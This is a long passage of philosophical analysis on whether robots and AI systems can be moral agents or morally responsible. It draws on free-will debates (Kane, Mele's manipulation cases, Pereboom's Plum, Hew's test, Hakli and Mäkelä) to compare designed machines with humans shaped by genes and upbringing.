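A natural objection is that these writers have changed the meaning of "moral agent". According to Brey (2014), definitions usually emphasise that moral agents can reason, judge and act with reference to right and wrong, that other people expect them to follow moral standards, and that they are morally responsible for what they do. People may expect an email filter to meet a standard, but it cannot think about right and wrong, and Floridi and Sanders themselves deny that it is responsible.

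Floridi and Sanders reply that the objection reduces all moral assessment to deciding who is to blame, which they call a juridical fallacy. Parents tell a small child that hitting is wrong long before she is responsible for what she does. A rescue dog that finds a missing climber does something good, though the dog is only playing a game. In both cases, they argue, people identify a source of good or evil without holding it responsible.

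These examples show that people can assess conduct without blaming anyone, which is useful when no individual is at fault. They do not show that everything assessed this way is a moral agent. It is good that the dog found the climber, but it would also have been good if the wind had carried his shouts to the rescuers, and the wind is not a moral agent. Parents correct the child partly because she is beginning to understand them. Oedipus is the least helpful example, because his story is tragic only if he can grasp what he has done. Nobody would call a falling rock that killed his father a moral agent without responsibility.

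Much of this dispute is therefore about what "moral agent" means. Someone who says that machines are not moral agents, meaning that they cannot deserve blame, can agree with Floridi and Sanders that machines are sources of good and evil. The parity argument is about whether programming prevents a machine from being the kind of moral agent that can deserve blame, and "mind-less morality" does not answer that question.

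### Beavers's warning

The change of meaning could still matter if people gradually forgot that it had happened. Anthony Beavers (2011), in *Moral machines and the threat of ethical nihilism*, fears that "moral" will change its meaning as "thinking" did. Alan Turing predicted in 1950 that people would one day speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to contradict them. Beavers suggests that this became easier once researchers began to treat thinking as a kind of computation. His phone is smart, but he does not consider it thoughtful, insightful or wise, and he asks what has become of those ideas.

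A moral version of Turing's test shows how this might happen to ethics. In the original test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. In 2000, Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser considered a Moral Turing Test, in which the conversation is about morality. The machine passes if judges cannot identify it more often than they would by chance.

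A machine could pass this version by talking well about ethics, however it behaved. Allen and his colleagues considered giving the judge anonymized descriptions of how a person and a machine had each acted in morally significant situations. But the judge might recognize the machine because it behaved better than people usually do, and it would be absurd to fail it for that. They suggested asking instead which of the two had acted less morally. The machine passes unless judges choose it significantly more often than the human. Even this test may be too easy, since people often behave badly, and we may reasonably expect more of a machine that has no greed or lust to resist.

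None of these tests checks whether the machine has a conscience. Beavers's argument goes roughly like this.

1. Engineers who want to build a moral machine need a procedure that it can carry out.
2. Kant's ethics and utilitarianism are hard to turn into such a procedure, partly because a machine cannot examine every fact that might be morally relevant.
3. Engineers therefore aim for good behaviour, and something like the Moral Turing Test tells them whether they have achieved it.
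4. A machine could pass without conscience, guilt or any other inner life.
5. So an inner life is not necessary for being moral, in machines or in humans.
6. Being responsible for something then means no more than having caused it.

Moor thought that an explicit ethical agent could act from ethics, and not merely in accordance with it, while lacking the consciousness and free will of a full ethical agent. If behaviour is all that matters, those features add nothing to moral agency, and the difference between the two kinds of agent disappears.

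Beavers calls this outcome ethical nihilism. It differs from moral error theory because people could still correctly say that some actions are right and others wrong. But they would lose the inner side of morality, such as the shame that stops a man from reading his sister's diary when nobody would know.

The argument's step from passing the test to being moral is too quick. A machine without a conscience might behave well, but this shows that morality does not require a conscience only if morality is just good behaviour. Even if it were, people might still need a conscience to behave well, just as fish need muscles to swim although submarines do not. And if a pill made people behave perfectly but left them unable to care about anyone, many of us would think they had lost something morally important. Floridi and Sanders can also reject the last step, because they reserve responsibility for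 agents with the right intentional states. Beavers's warning applies better to people who adopt their idea of accountability but forget that they distinguish it from responsibility.

In *What Can A Robot Teach Us about Kantian Ethics?*, Beavers supports the point with a different argument. For Kant, the moral law can appear to an agent as an "ought" only if the agent is able to break it, so a robot that was a genuine moral agent would have to be able to do evil. Beavers argues that we cannot morally want this, and should want robots that merely simulate moral behaviour. He then asks why we should want anything different for humans. He concludes that Kant's ethics rests on a hidden religious assumption that humans are fallen creatures.

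A simpler answer to his question is that engineers wrong nobody by choosing not to build a robot capable of cruelty. Humans already exist and have their own lives to lead, so turning them into reliable simulators would take something from them.

### White's answer

Jeffrey White, in *Autonomous Reboot*, takes Beavers's warning seriously, but wants to avoid nihilism by raising the standard for machines instead of lowering it for humans. He objects to using one idea of autonomy for people and a weaker one for their tools. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, for example, proposed fitting military robots with a "moral governor", a system that restricts what they may do. In Kant's terms, a robot with such a governor is not autonomous, because its rules come from someone else. White therefore thinks it is not a moral agent, however well it behaves.

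White wants a single Kantian account of moral agency that requires both humans and machines to be rational and govern themselves. Ryan Tonkens argued in 2009 that nobody could ethically build such a machine, because its makers would be treating it merely as a means to their own ends, which Kant forbids. It would also deserve the same standing as a human, which Tonkens assumed machine ethicists did not want to grant. White accepts that the right kind of machine must have human rights, and argues that we have a duty to create such machines.

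White bases this partly on the original meaning of autonomy. The ancient Greeks called a city autonomous if it lived by its own laws. He infers that self-government belongs first to communities, and that a person is someone who takes part in a shared life and helps to shape it. He also agrees with Wendell Wallach that moral judgment comes from many abilities working together in one being, so engineers cannot supply it by adding a separate moral component.

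This blocks Beavers's argument, because if a well-behaved tool was never a moral agent, its lack of a conscience doesn't show whether moral agents need one. But White does this by bringing back the requirement that moral agents be free, so he has to face the parity argument again. He needs to explain why a child whose parents taught her not to steal can come to govern herself, and what would have to happen inside a robot for it to come to govern itself too.

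White also claims that if we cannot make ethics explicit enough to build fully moral machines, our justification of morality has gaps. That seems too strong, because a judge can give good reasons for a verdict without being able to write a program that would reach it.

### Nadeau's logical androids

Sullins reports that Joseph Nadeau also kept free will as a condition of moral agency, but thought that only a machine that fully thought out its reasons by strict logic could meet it. Nadeau was right to connect freedom with reasons. A woman who votes for a party because her parents did, without ever asking herself why, seems less free in that choice than someone who has thought about it. On this view, programming need not make a machine unfree, and might even help it to be free.

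But logic only shows what follows from the premises. A theorem prover given the premise that old people's pain does not matter can deduce, without error, that a nurse may ignore a patient's screams. To think its reasons out fully, it would have to justify its premises too, which it could do only from further premises. It would face the same regress that Galen Strawson describes in people.

Strict logic also works badly when rules conflict. Suppose a robot carer must answer every question truthfully and must never distress a patient, and a frightened man asks whether he is dying. If he is, the robot can prove both that it is allowed to tell him and that it is not. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so the robot could also prove that it should turn off his heating. A sensible nurse would notice the conflict and decide which rule mattered more.

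Even with consistent premises, the robot might never finish reasoning. Alonzo Church and Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every statement in first-order logic, whether it follows from a given set of premises. A prover searching for a proof that an action is permitted may run forever if no proof exists. Someone has to set a limit on the search, and an agent that stops early has not fully thought out its reasons.

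Nadeau's standard is therefore too strict even for his androids. A weaker standard, under which agents are freer the better they examine their reasons, would not favour machines just for being machines. Today's language models do not work by strict deduction either, though, like people, they can use theorem provers.

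## The view that human choice is different in kind

Libertarians about free will reject the parity argument's premise about humans. They think a person sometimes has two futures really open to her, and that it is up to her which one comes about. If they are right, people are not "meat-bots", and they have something that an ordinary programmed machine lacks.

Palmer (2025), reviewing philosopher Robert Kane's last book, *The Complex Tapestry of Free Will*, identifies two old worries about this view. An undetermined action might be a matter of chance, and libertarians have usually explained such actions by appealing to mysterious forms of agency. Kane spent decades trying to answer both worries without going beyond ordinary science.

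### Kane's self-forming choices

In *Libertarianism*, Kane (2009) holds, much as Galen Strawson does, that a person whose choice follows from her character and motives is ultimately responsible for it only if her earlier choices helped to form them. The same condition applies to those earlier choices, and Kane stops the regress by concluding that responsible people must have made some choices that nothing in their earlier character or circumstances was sufficient to produce. He calls these choices self-forming actions.

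These choices need not be common. A man who has made himself honest through them may now be unable to cheat a customer, but Kane would still say that the man gives the right change of his own free will. Kane therefore accepts Frankfurt's claim that people can be responsible when they could not have done otherwise, but denies that this could be true of every choice in a person's life.

In his main example, a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting sees an assault in an alley.

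1. Her conscience tells her to stop and get help, and her ambition tells her to go on.
2. The conflict stirs up a kind of chaos in her brain, which makes it sensitive to tiny undetermined events in her neurons.
3. Two networks of neurons compete, one carrying her moral reasons and the other her ambitious ones. Each creates undetermined noise that obstructs the other.
4. She is trying to make both choices at once. When one network reaches a threshold despite the noise, she has chosen.
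5. Whichever way she chooses, she acts on purpose and for reasons that she accepts at that moment, and the choice helps to form her character.

The second and third steps are conjectures about the brain. *Sapolsky Freedom and Libertarian Freedom* defends a similar view about what it calls torn decisions. Determinists can agree that people make torn decisions, because the definition leaves open whether those decisions are undetermined.

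### Whether the outcome is only luck

Suppose the businesswoman stops to help, but a second woman, exactly like her up to that moment, with the same character, reasons and inner struggle, walks on. If the choice was undetermined, both outcomes were possible. Nothing about the two women explains why only one helped, so the difference looks like luck, and it seems unfair to praise one and blame the other.

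Kane replies that chance can interfere with an action without making it any less the agent's own. A husband arguing with his wife swings his arm down on her favourite glass table. Undetermined events in his nerves make it uncertain whether the table will break, but it does. "Chance did it, not me" would be a poor excuse. Kane also imagines three assassins whose chances of killing a prime minister are 50, 80 and 100 per cent, depending on how much their arms waver. If all three succeed, they are equally guilty. Kane accepts that the wavering reduces an assassin's control, but not that it reduces the assassin's responsibility.

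The businesswoman's case is meant to work the same way, except that the obstacle to each choice is her own desire to make the other. Whichever network wins, she succeeds at something she was trying to do. She does not have to control individual neurons, since nobody does that even to raise an arm.

This shows that an undetermined action can belong to the person who does it, but the objection was about the difference between the two women. The assassin wanted one thing and chance affected only whether he got it, whereas the businesswoman wanted two things and chance seems to decide which she gets. Kane recognizes this difference and thinks her double effort makes up for it, but it is strange to say that she is trying both to stop and to walk on. He replies that the brain can work on several tasks in parallel, but her brain may do this without her trying to do both things. *Wanting, Willing,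 Trying and Kane's Theory of Free Will* finds that Kane sometimes relies on her wanting both things and sometimes on her trying to do both, and argues that the criticisms of the double effort still hold.

### The agent as a cause

Other libertarians think that Kane's account leaves out the woman herself. If her desires and beliefs cause the choice, she seems to be only the place where they conflict. Philosophers call this the problem of the disappearing agent. According to agent causation, a theory that goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, the person as a whole causes her choice. Her power to do so depends on her physical make-up but does not reduce to what her parts do.

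This gives her back control, but it does not obviously remove the luck. Her double had the same power and used it differently, and we still cannot explain why. Kane rejects such special agent causes because they have no place in the sciences. Caruso, in *Kane is Not Able*, agrees that naturalists like himself would have to take Kane's theory seriously if it made sense without such extras.

The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell thinks biology can explain agent causation without any mystery. *Naturalising Agent Causation* (Potter and Mitchell, 2022) uses the example of a bacterium swimming towards food. The same chemical can produce different movements depending on the cell's metabolism, the temperature and what the bacterium met a moment ago, so the whole cell steers, rather than a simple chain of signals from receptor to tail. It steers towards food because its ancestors survived by doing so,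 and in this sense the chemical means something good to it.

Brains make this much more elaborate. When a woman smells smoke and runs, the pattern in her neurons makes her run because of what it means to her, not because of its exact details. Christian List makes a similar argument about intentions. Potter and Mitchell add that the meaning belongs to the whole organism, because it is the organism that survives or dies. Her reasons are therefore her own, not just events inside her. Potter and Mitchell do not think bacteria have free will, which also requires an ability to reason about one's reasons.

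This is a good answer to the suggestion that people are controlled by their parts. It still treats people as entirely physical, and Closer To Truth's *Mitchell's Free Agents* sums up the view as "no ghost, just the machine doing the work". A sceptic can accept nearly all of it. Acting for one's own reasons is not enough by itself to deserve blame, because nobody chose the natural selection and early learning that gave smoke its meaning. Mitchell has defended his view against Sapolsky in *Undetermined (2025)*, and Sapolsky answered his critics in *In defense of our lives as biological machines (2025)*.

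Mitchell also rejects determinism. In *Reframing the Free Will Debate*, Potter, Ellis and Mitchell (2025) complain that even libertarians usually imagine a determined process that chance occasionally interrupts. They find little evidence that single quantum events can sway a decision this way. In their view, physical quantities never have exact values, and in chaotic systems such as the brain this inexactness grows until the present no longer fixes the future. They cite simulations of three black holes in which differences smaller than the Planck length, the smallest length they think physics allows, changed the outcome.

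If so, open futures are everywhere, and the puzzle is how an organism controls which one happens. A person then acts against a background of chance, but chance doesn't decide for her. This helps explain how someone who knows what she wants can keep a steady hand, but it helps less with the businesswoman, who has to settle which of her wants to act on. Compatibilists could add that they have always said control is what matters. The physics is also less settled than Potter and colleagues suggest, since some interpretations of quantum mechanics, such as many-worlds, are deterministic.

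### A machine with a source of true chance

Adding a random factor to Bringsjord's robot PERI would not make it free on any of these views. Kane requires more than chance, but engineers could build more than chance into a robot. Suppose a hospital robot is carrying blood samples to a laboratory when it finds a man collapsed in the corridor. One of its networks favours stopping and the other favours delivering the samples on time. Each disturbs the other with noise from a device that measures radioactive decay, which standard physics treats as truly random. The first network to reach a threshold determines what the robot does, and the result strengthens that network for next time.

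This robot matches Kane's description if "wants", "tries" and "accepts" accurately describe what it does. In that case, it would be arbitrary to exclude the robot because its noise comes from a device instead of from neurons. If those words don't apply, the robot lacks a will, and a random source would not give it one. In both cases, indeterminism does not separate people from machines.

A libertarian has to exclude the robot on other grounds. Kane says free acts must not be controlled by other agents, and the engineers may have set the two networks so that the robot would stop nine times out of ten. But parents also try to raise children who will stop, so this objection depends on whether design differs from upbringing, a question that Alfred Mele's history condition addresses. Someone who believes in agent causation can say that the robot as a whole has no causal power of its own. They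 would then need a reason to think that people have this power, other than our feeling of being in charge.

Mitchell's approach gives a more useful test. An ordinary computer is close to the deterministic picture that Potter and colleagues reject for brains, because a simulation restarted from the same numbers gives the same results. They probably would not base the difference on that alone, since weather is not fixed in advance either, and it is not free. Potter and Mitchell also require, among other things, activity that starts within the system and a history that has made some things good or bad for it. A language model has a history of training, but its training scores reflect what its developers wanted, and it does nothing to maintain itself. A robot that had to find its own energy and repair itself might come closer to meeting these criteria. Potter and Mitchell say explicitly that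 living organisms need not be the only agents, and they treat their criteria as matters of degree.

An essay in The Philosophers' Magazine suggests a stricter view. When iron rusts, we can say equally well that the oxygen acts on the iron or that the iron acts on the oxygen. The essay concludes that talk of agency in inanimate things extends the concept beyond where it belongs. This seems right about rust, but it is less convincing about a robot that finds a door locked and takes another corridor, because we have a clear reason to say that the robot, and not the door, acted.

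### Whether human minds are computers

Bringsjord's reason for separating PERI from its programmers went beyond free will. He rejects computationalism, the view that human minds are computers, or software that could run on one. He has argued that people can do hypercomputation, solving problems that no ordinary computer could solve however long it ran. He also appeals to Gödel's theorem that a consistent formal system containing enough arithmetic cannot prove some arithmetical truths. If a mathematician can see that such a statement is true, the argument goes, her mind is not that system. The usual reply is that she can see this only if she knows the system is consistent, and nobody knows that about a system as complicated as a human brain.

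In a paper published in 2008, Bringsjord added an argument from the history of AI.

1. If computationalism is true, the world's best scientists and engineers will succeed in building machines with human cognitive powers after some number of years, counting from 1950.
2. They have not succeeded after that number of years.
3. So computationalism is false.

He asked believers in computationalism how many years of failure would make them doubt it, and none gave a number. He thought fifty years was long enough, and remarked that the smartest machines could not out-talk a sharp toddler.

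The remark about toddlers is now false. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, says ChatGPT, released in 2022, can converse in flawless language, solve maths problems and logic puzzles, and explain complex ideas. Later systems can do far more. Fifty years was too short a deadline, and a long failure was weak evidence anyway, since centuries of failure to build a flying machine never showed that birds were more than physical.

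Some critics still refuse to say that a language model knows or understands anything, any more than a library does. Bringsjord can agree with them. He can also argue that the success of language models does not prove computationalism, since a machine may achieve the same result as a mind by a different method, as an aeroplane flies differently from a bird. His case now has to rest on Gödel, hypercomputation or consciousness. He had already said that his wider argument did not depend on the fifty years.

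Kevin Mitchell makes a related prediction in *Intelligence requires agency (2023)*, a reposted extract from his book *Free Agents*. He argues that passive observation cannot teach a system about causes. To find out whether one event causes another, you have to prevent the first and see whether the second still happens. He infers that general intelligence will not arise in systems that only receive data passively. That may be correct, but AI agents now also act on their environments. An agent that changes a line of code and reruns the program to see whether the error disappears is performing the kind of test he describes.

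Even if Bringsjord is right that minds are not computers, it does not follow that human choices are free. A process that no computer could carry out might still be determined or partly random, and Strawson's regress would apply to it too.

### Making things and acting well

Some philosophers look for the difference not in physics but in practical reason, the ability to decide what to do and what to aim at. For Aristotle, an act is voluntary if its source lies in the agent, so a man carried away by the wind does not move voluntarily. He also distinguished production (*poiesis*) from action (*praxis*). A baker produces a loaf, and we can judge the loaf without knowing anything about her. When she honestly tells a customer that the bread is stale, the point of doing so is the act itself and the kind of person it helps her become.

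Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, argue that machines only produce. A cash machine that pays out the right amount is reliable, not honest. A more advanced machine may work out how to reach a goal, but its algorithm fixes the goal in advance, so the machine chooses only the means. They add that morality concerns a whole life, whereas the machines of the time were experts in single areas such as chess.

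General-purpose language models have made this last point out of date. The point about ends is harder to assess. Aristotle himself thought that people deliberate about means rather than ends. A doctor, for example, does not deliberate about whether to heal. A neo-Aristotelian can answer that people still come to see some ends as worth having, through upbringing and experience, and can give up a career or even their lives for them. But the neo-Aristotelian then has to explain why a machine could not acquire ends through training. Saying that it cannot depart from its algorithm is not enough, because people cannot depart from the workings of their brains either.

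The account is more promising when it claims that honest action is good for the baker herself. If nothing can make a machine's existence go well or badly, the machine can make honest statements but cannot live well by making them. Potter and Mitchell's requirement that things matter to the system leads to much the same conclusion.

### Rules that an agent gives itself

For Kant, a moral agent must be autonomous, meaning that she acts on a law her own reason gives her. A woman tempted to borrow money she cannot repay can ask whether she could want everyone to act on the same principle. She acts autonomously if she refrains because she sees that she could not, but not if she refrains only because her father told her to, since that rule comes from outside her own reason.

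Tonkens, whose criticism of Kantian machines White set out to answer, thought that this creates a problem for people who want to build perfectly moral machines, because the more completely they guarantee a robot's good behaviour, the less it counts as a moral agent. As White reports, Tonkens takes their goal to be a robot that always acts ethically, not one that merely can. Such a robot "would not possess free will", because the rules in its program would determine everything it did. A military robot of this kind could not refuse a sound order to fire. Its makers would not want it to be free in Kant's sense because, as Beavers said, it could then do evil.

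Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, question the assumption that freedom and ethics conflict. They argue that ethics is an internal constraint on autonomy, so an autonomous machine could not do whatever it liked. Kant also denied that freedom should be defined as the ability to choose against the moral law. A person who could never bring herself to torture anyone is no less free for that. Tonkens's objection to the source of the robot's rules is stronger. If the robot obeys them only because someone installed them, it would have obeyed cruel rules just as faithfully.

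### Hew's condition, and whether a child meets it

In *Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies (2015)*, Patrick Hew turned the demand for self-given rules into a test. We trace a system's rules to whoever or whatever supplied them, then trace the supplier's own rules the same way, and so on. Under his test, if every such chain reaches a human outside the system after a finite number of steps, the system is not a moral agent, and those humans are responsible for what it does.

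A mousetrap fails Hew's test. A program that learns from experience rewrites some of its own rules, but it also fails, because humans wrote the fixed program that does the rewriting. Hew thought that neural networks fail too if humans determine their connections by training them. Adding more steps does not help, since a mousetrap would still fail if it were built by a machine that another machine had built. To pass, a system would have to rewrite even the part that does the rewriting, until nothing humans had supplied remained. Hew considered this beyond foreseeable technology. An AI system that designed the training of its successor, which then did the same, would come closer to passing.

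An adult of sound mind meets Hew's condition because he counts her among the suppliers of her own rules, but he does not explain how she became one. A girl of six may share her sweets because her parents taught her to, and also because of the genes that shape how she learns. Her parents passed on those genes, but natural selection produced them, and natural selection is not a human. Her rules therefore do not come entirely from humans, so she meets the condition if it is read literally, and so does a newborn baby. Hew can accept this, since he offers only a necessary condition for moral agency, but the baby meets it because nobody wrote her rules rather than because she governs herself.

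If we instead count her parents as the suppliers of her genes, the girl fails Hew's test until she starts to supply rules of her own. She may begin by objecting that her brother never shares, and later decide that sharing only with friends is unfair. But she works this out with a capacity for learning that she did not design, and Hew disqualifies the learning program because it did not design its own. He could answer that growing up changes even the way she learns, whereas the program's method stays fixed. That would distinguish her from the programs he discusses, but a future machine might also change the way it learns.

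## Whether design by others differs from genes and upbringing

Hew's test depends only on who supplied an agent's rules. Alfred Mele, a philosopher at Florida State University, thinks it also matters how an agent came to have its values. He explained why in *Autonomous Agents* (1995) with a story about two philosophers. Ann works twelve hours a day, every day, and loves it. Beth is just as talented, but she values many things more than philosophy, and she has thought carefully about why. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. When he can't persuade her, he hires psychologists to work out what drives Ann, and brainwashers to secretly give Beth the same values and erase the ones that compete with them. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it as much, and fully approves of her new life when she reflects on it.

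Mele thinks that Ann is autonomous, meaning that she governs herself, and that Beth no longer is. The two women now have the same values and think about them in the same way, so the difference must lie in how they got those values. Harry Frankfurt disagreed. He held that a person who acts on a desire she wholeheartedly endorses is responsible for what she does, however she came to have the desire.

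Beth's long days harm nobody, so her story tells us little about blame. *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) discusses a more violent pair of Mele's characters, Chuck and Sally. Chuck enjoys killing people. When he was younger, he had mixed feelings about torturing animals, and he freely set out to get rid of those feelings. Sally was one of the kindest people on earth until last night, when psychologists replaced her values with Chuck's while she slept. Her memory is intact, so her new desire to kill her neighbour George surprises her. She thinks it over, finds that it fits her new values, and kills him that afternoon. Many people judge that Chuck is responsible for his murders but that Sally is not responsible for killing George.

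If they are right, the parity argument can be answered. Causes they didn't choose shaped both Chuck and Sally at some point, yet only Sally has an excuse. Perhaps a robot has the same excuse, while ordinary people are more like Chuck.

### Values that an agent cannot shed

Mele's test for a bad history uses the idea of shedding a pro-attitude, which means getting rid of it or greatly weakening it. A pro-attitude is practically unsheddable if the agent's own psychology prevents her from deliberately creating conditions in which she could shed it. It is compelled, roughly, if something has forced it on her and it is practically unsheddable. Mele holds that a pro-attitude is authentically the agent's own only if it is not compelled, or if she arranged the compulsion herself. Unlike Beth, a smoker who hires a hypnotist to make him loathe cigarettes for ever arranges the compulsion himself, so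 his loathing can still be his own.

The test also covers agents who never had any earlier values. Mele wrote that if a devil created someone with values that person could not shed, those values would be compelled, even though the devil had overridden nothing. He also considered Athena, an imaginary woman who appears by magic as an adult but can shed any value she starts with. He thought that if such a being is possible, her values could be her own from the first moment. On this account, having a maker is a problem only if the maker also makes the agent's values impossible to shed.

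### A robot with every human ability

Hakli and Mäkelä argue that a robot might not be responsible even if it were conscious, had emotions, reflected on its values and adopted the ones it found best supported by reasons. Granting the robot these abilities avoids the usual exchange, in which philosophers who deny that robots can be responsible pick an ability that robots lack, such as consciousness or self-reflection, and roboticists reply that they will build it into a later robot.

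1. An agent is morally responsible only if it is autonomous, at least to some extent.
2. An agent is not autonomous in acting on compelled pro-attitudes.
3. Engineers give a robot its basic pro-attitudes, and it cannot shed them.
4. So those pro-attitudes are compelled, and this undermines the robot's responsibility for whatever it does because of them.

*How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* classes this as an in-principle objection, because it does not depend on the limits of current machines.

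Hakli and Mäkelä argue that a robot would still be compelled even if it learned its own values. Many robots learn by reinforcement, trying different actions and coming to favour the ones that score well. They say such a robot still needs a reward function, the rule that gives the scores. What it learns may surprise its designers, but without some objective it would have no motive to do anything, even learn. They count the reward function as a pro-attitude that compels the robot, because it guides everything the robot learns and the robot cannot shed it.

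A standard objection is that genes and upbringing program humans too. Hakli and Mäkelä accept that outside causes may determine human characters, but say that the kind of determination is what matters. They imagine a soldier's son who takes over his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a couple of years of bloodshed he grows uncomfortable, reconsiders what he is doing, gives up almost everything he believed in and becomes a peace activist. The story is believable about a man, but they doubt that anyone could tell it about a robot, and give the comic example of a factory robot that got bored and now does maths.

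The example does not fit well with what they have granted. The son reflects on his values and adopts better ones, which their imaginary robot can also do. If the robot really can do this, it can shed at least some of its values. If it can't, it lacks an ability the son has after all.

Hakli and Mäkelä could answer that a fixed reward function always lies behind the robot's reflection, but something lies behind the son's reflection too. He starts to doubt because killing makes him uncomfortable, and he presumably neither chose nor could shed the part of human nature that makes him feel that way. Hakli and Mäkelä also say that a compulsion need not come from an agent. Natural selection can therefore compel a value just as an engineer can, and by the same test, people's concern to avoid pain or to be loved looks compelled.

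A better answer might be that humans have many inborn concerns and can use one to check another, as the son's pity checked his obedience, while a robot with a single objective cannot. That difference is real, but it depends only on the number of aims, and engineers can give a robot several. Hakli and Mäkelä offer their argument as an explanation of the common intuition about robots, not as proof that the intuition is correct.

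Hakli and Mäkelä began with human groups, which are also artificial agents. The members of a company set its purpose and its way of making decisions, so it can seem unfair to blame the company in its own right. But a company can act only through its members, whereas a robot can act without continuous human control, so they needed Mele's account. In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), they add that if robots are not moral agents, working in a team with humans does not make them partly responsible.

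### From a button to an ordinary childhood

Derk Pereboom's best-known argument against compatibilism also starts with manipulation, but he uses it to excuse everyone. He describes four versions of a man called Professor Plum, who kills White for selfish reasons. De Marco and Cyr summarise them.

1. Neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain by remote control. Just before he thinks about White, they press a button that makes his reasoning strongly egoistic, and this leads inevitably to his decision to kill. He would not have killed White otherwise.
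2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the beginning of his life to reason egoistically much of the time, intending that he would one day kill White.
3. Nobody programmed Plum, but he grew up in an egoistic society that gave him the same tendencies.
4. Plum is an ordinary man in a deterministic world. He has the same tendencies, and nobody manipulated him.

In each version Plum responds to reasons, and his considered attitudes support what he does, so he meets the usual compatibilist conditions. Pereboom argues that no two neighbouring versions differ in a way that matters to responsibility. For example, it should not matter whether the scientists intervene a few seconds or forty years before the murder. So if Plum is not responsible when the scientists press the button, he is not responsible in the ordinary world either.

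Hakli and Mäkelä's robot closely resembles Plum in the case where Pereboom has scientists program him at the start of his life. To excuse the robot and still blame ordinary people, Hakli and Mäkelä have to stop Pereboom's argument somewhere between that case and the ordinary childhood. The natural place is between the case where scientists shape Plum and the case where a society does, since a society has no plan for him. But a society can shape a boy as thoroughly as scientists can, and he has no more say in it.

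### The goddess and the zygote

Mele's zygote argument sharpens the same difficulty by removing all interference after conception. Diana, a goddess, knows the laws of nature and the complete state of her deterministic universe. She wants a certain event to happen in thirty years, so she assembles a zygote in a woman called Mary, atom by atom, knowing exactly what it will lead to. The zygote grows into Ernie, a man with excellent self-control. Thirty years later, he thinks rationally about what to do and acts in a way that brings about the event.

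*On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* compares Ernie with Bernie, who is exactly like Ernie except that his zygote formed in the ordinary way.

1. Ernie is not responsible for doing what Diana designed him to do.
2. Ernie and Bernie do not differ in any way that matters to responsibility.
3. So Bernie is not responsible for doing the same thing, and neither is anyone else in a deterministic world.

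A robot is much more like Ernie than Beth or Sally, because engineers who build a robot do not erase the values of an earlier one. This is awkward for Hakli and Mäkelä, who introduce their argument with Beth. What excuses Beth may not excuse Ernie, since the brainwashers overrode her ability to think about her own values, while Diana overrode nothing in Ernie. As Gudmunsen reports in *Artificial Moral Agency* (2023), Mele himself has advised compatibilists to consider Ernie free and responsible, on the grounds that the origin of his zygote makes no significant difference.

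Hakli and Mäkelä could still appeal to the devil's creature, which cannot shed its values. A robot with a fixed goal may be unable to shed its values either, whereas nothing in the zygote story implies that Ernie cannot shed his. This difference would excuse the robot and not Ernie, but it would do so because the robot's values are fixed rather than because somebody designed it.

Libertarians face this problem too, because manipulation seems to excuse people even when determinism is false. In an example from De Marco and Cyr, Paru starts out as kind as Sally did, and manipulators change her in the same way. She dislikes her neighbours, who are twins. Until the last moment, the past and the laws of nature leave open whether she will kill one twin, kill the other or faint. She kills one. She could have done otherwise, in a sense that many libertarians require, but she seems no more responsible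 than Sally. De Marco and Cyr know of only one published case that combines this kind of openness with design from the start, and they find it hard to construct one in which the agent clearly lacks responsibility. So the problem that libertarians share mainly concerns people like Sally rather than people like Ernie.

### Accepting that the designed agent is responsible

Compatibilists can reply to these cases in two ways. One, called the hard-line reply, is that the agent is responsible after all. Frankfurt said this about almost every case, and once wrote that there was no paradox in supposing that a manipulator might create a morally free agent. On this view, a robot that wholeheartedly endorsed its desires would be responsible for acting on them, whoever put them there. Anyone who gives this reply must also accept that Sally is responsible for murdering George.

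John Martin Fischer takes the hard line only when the agent was designed from the start. He excuses the Plum whose brain the scientists alter by remote control, because the process that leads to the murder is not really Plum's own. He does not excuse the Plum they programmed at birth, because that Plum has never had any other way of reasoning, and it is still his own even though scientists planned it. This distinction seems sensible, and it counts against Hakli and Mäkelä's view, because robots have never had any other way of reasoning either.

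Michael McKenna reads Pereboom's cases in reverse, starting with the ordinary Plum. He says an open-minded person should not yet have decided whether this man is responsible. If no two neighbouring cases differ in a way that affects responsibility, that person should be equally undecided about the Plum with the button. McKenna also points to new parents and religious converts who report sudden, deep changes that they neither foresaw nor controlled. People do not usually excuse them for what they do afterwards. Unlike Sally's taste for killing, however, a convert's new faith generally has some connection with her earlier life, such as a loss or an old doubt.

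Another hard-line suggestion is that the manipulator distracts us. We blame Diana and wrongly infer that Ernie must be innocent. Philosophers test this with a case that has no manipulator. Natalie is as sweet as Sally was, but a strange electromagnetic storm passes over her house and changes her values overnight in much the same way. She too kills her neighbour. If Natalie seems as innocent as Sally, then our feelings about a manipulator cannot fully explain why Sally seems innocent.

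### Looking for a difference

The other way to reply, called the soft-line reply, is to agree that the agent is not responsible and find something that ordinary people have and she lacks. *Manipulation cases in free will and moral responsibility, part 2* divides soft-line replies into those that focus on how the manipulation bypassed the victim's abilities and those that focus on the manipulator. Bypassing explains why Sally is not responsible, but it doesn't explain Ernie's case. Anyone who gives a soft-line reply about robots therefore usually has to explain why another agent's involvement matters.

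Robyn Repko Waller thinks that the other agent's intention matters. On her view, a person deserves less blame for an action if somebody else effectively intended her to do it and intervened to bring it about, unless she arranged this herself. Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias look instead for an action's causal source, the factor most strongly and reliably connected with it. When a woman travels home, the source is normally her own decision, which passes a test much like List's test for causal control. In Ernie's case, they think the source is Diana rather than his own decision.

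In the 2023 thesis, Gudmunsen combines these ideas but drops the requirement of intention. On this account, an agent is not responsible for an action if another agent's action was its causal source. If Diana knows that putting the zygote in Mary will also change what Mary does twenty years later, but does not aim at that change, she still seems to have manipulated Mary.

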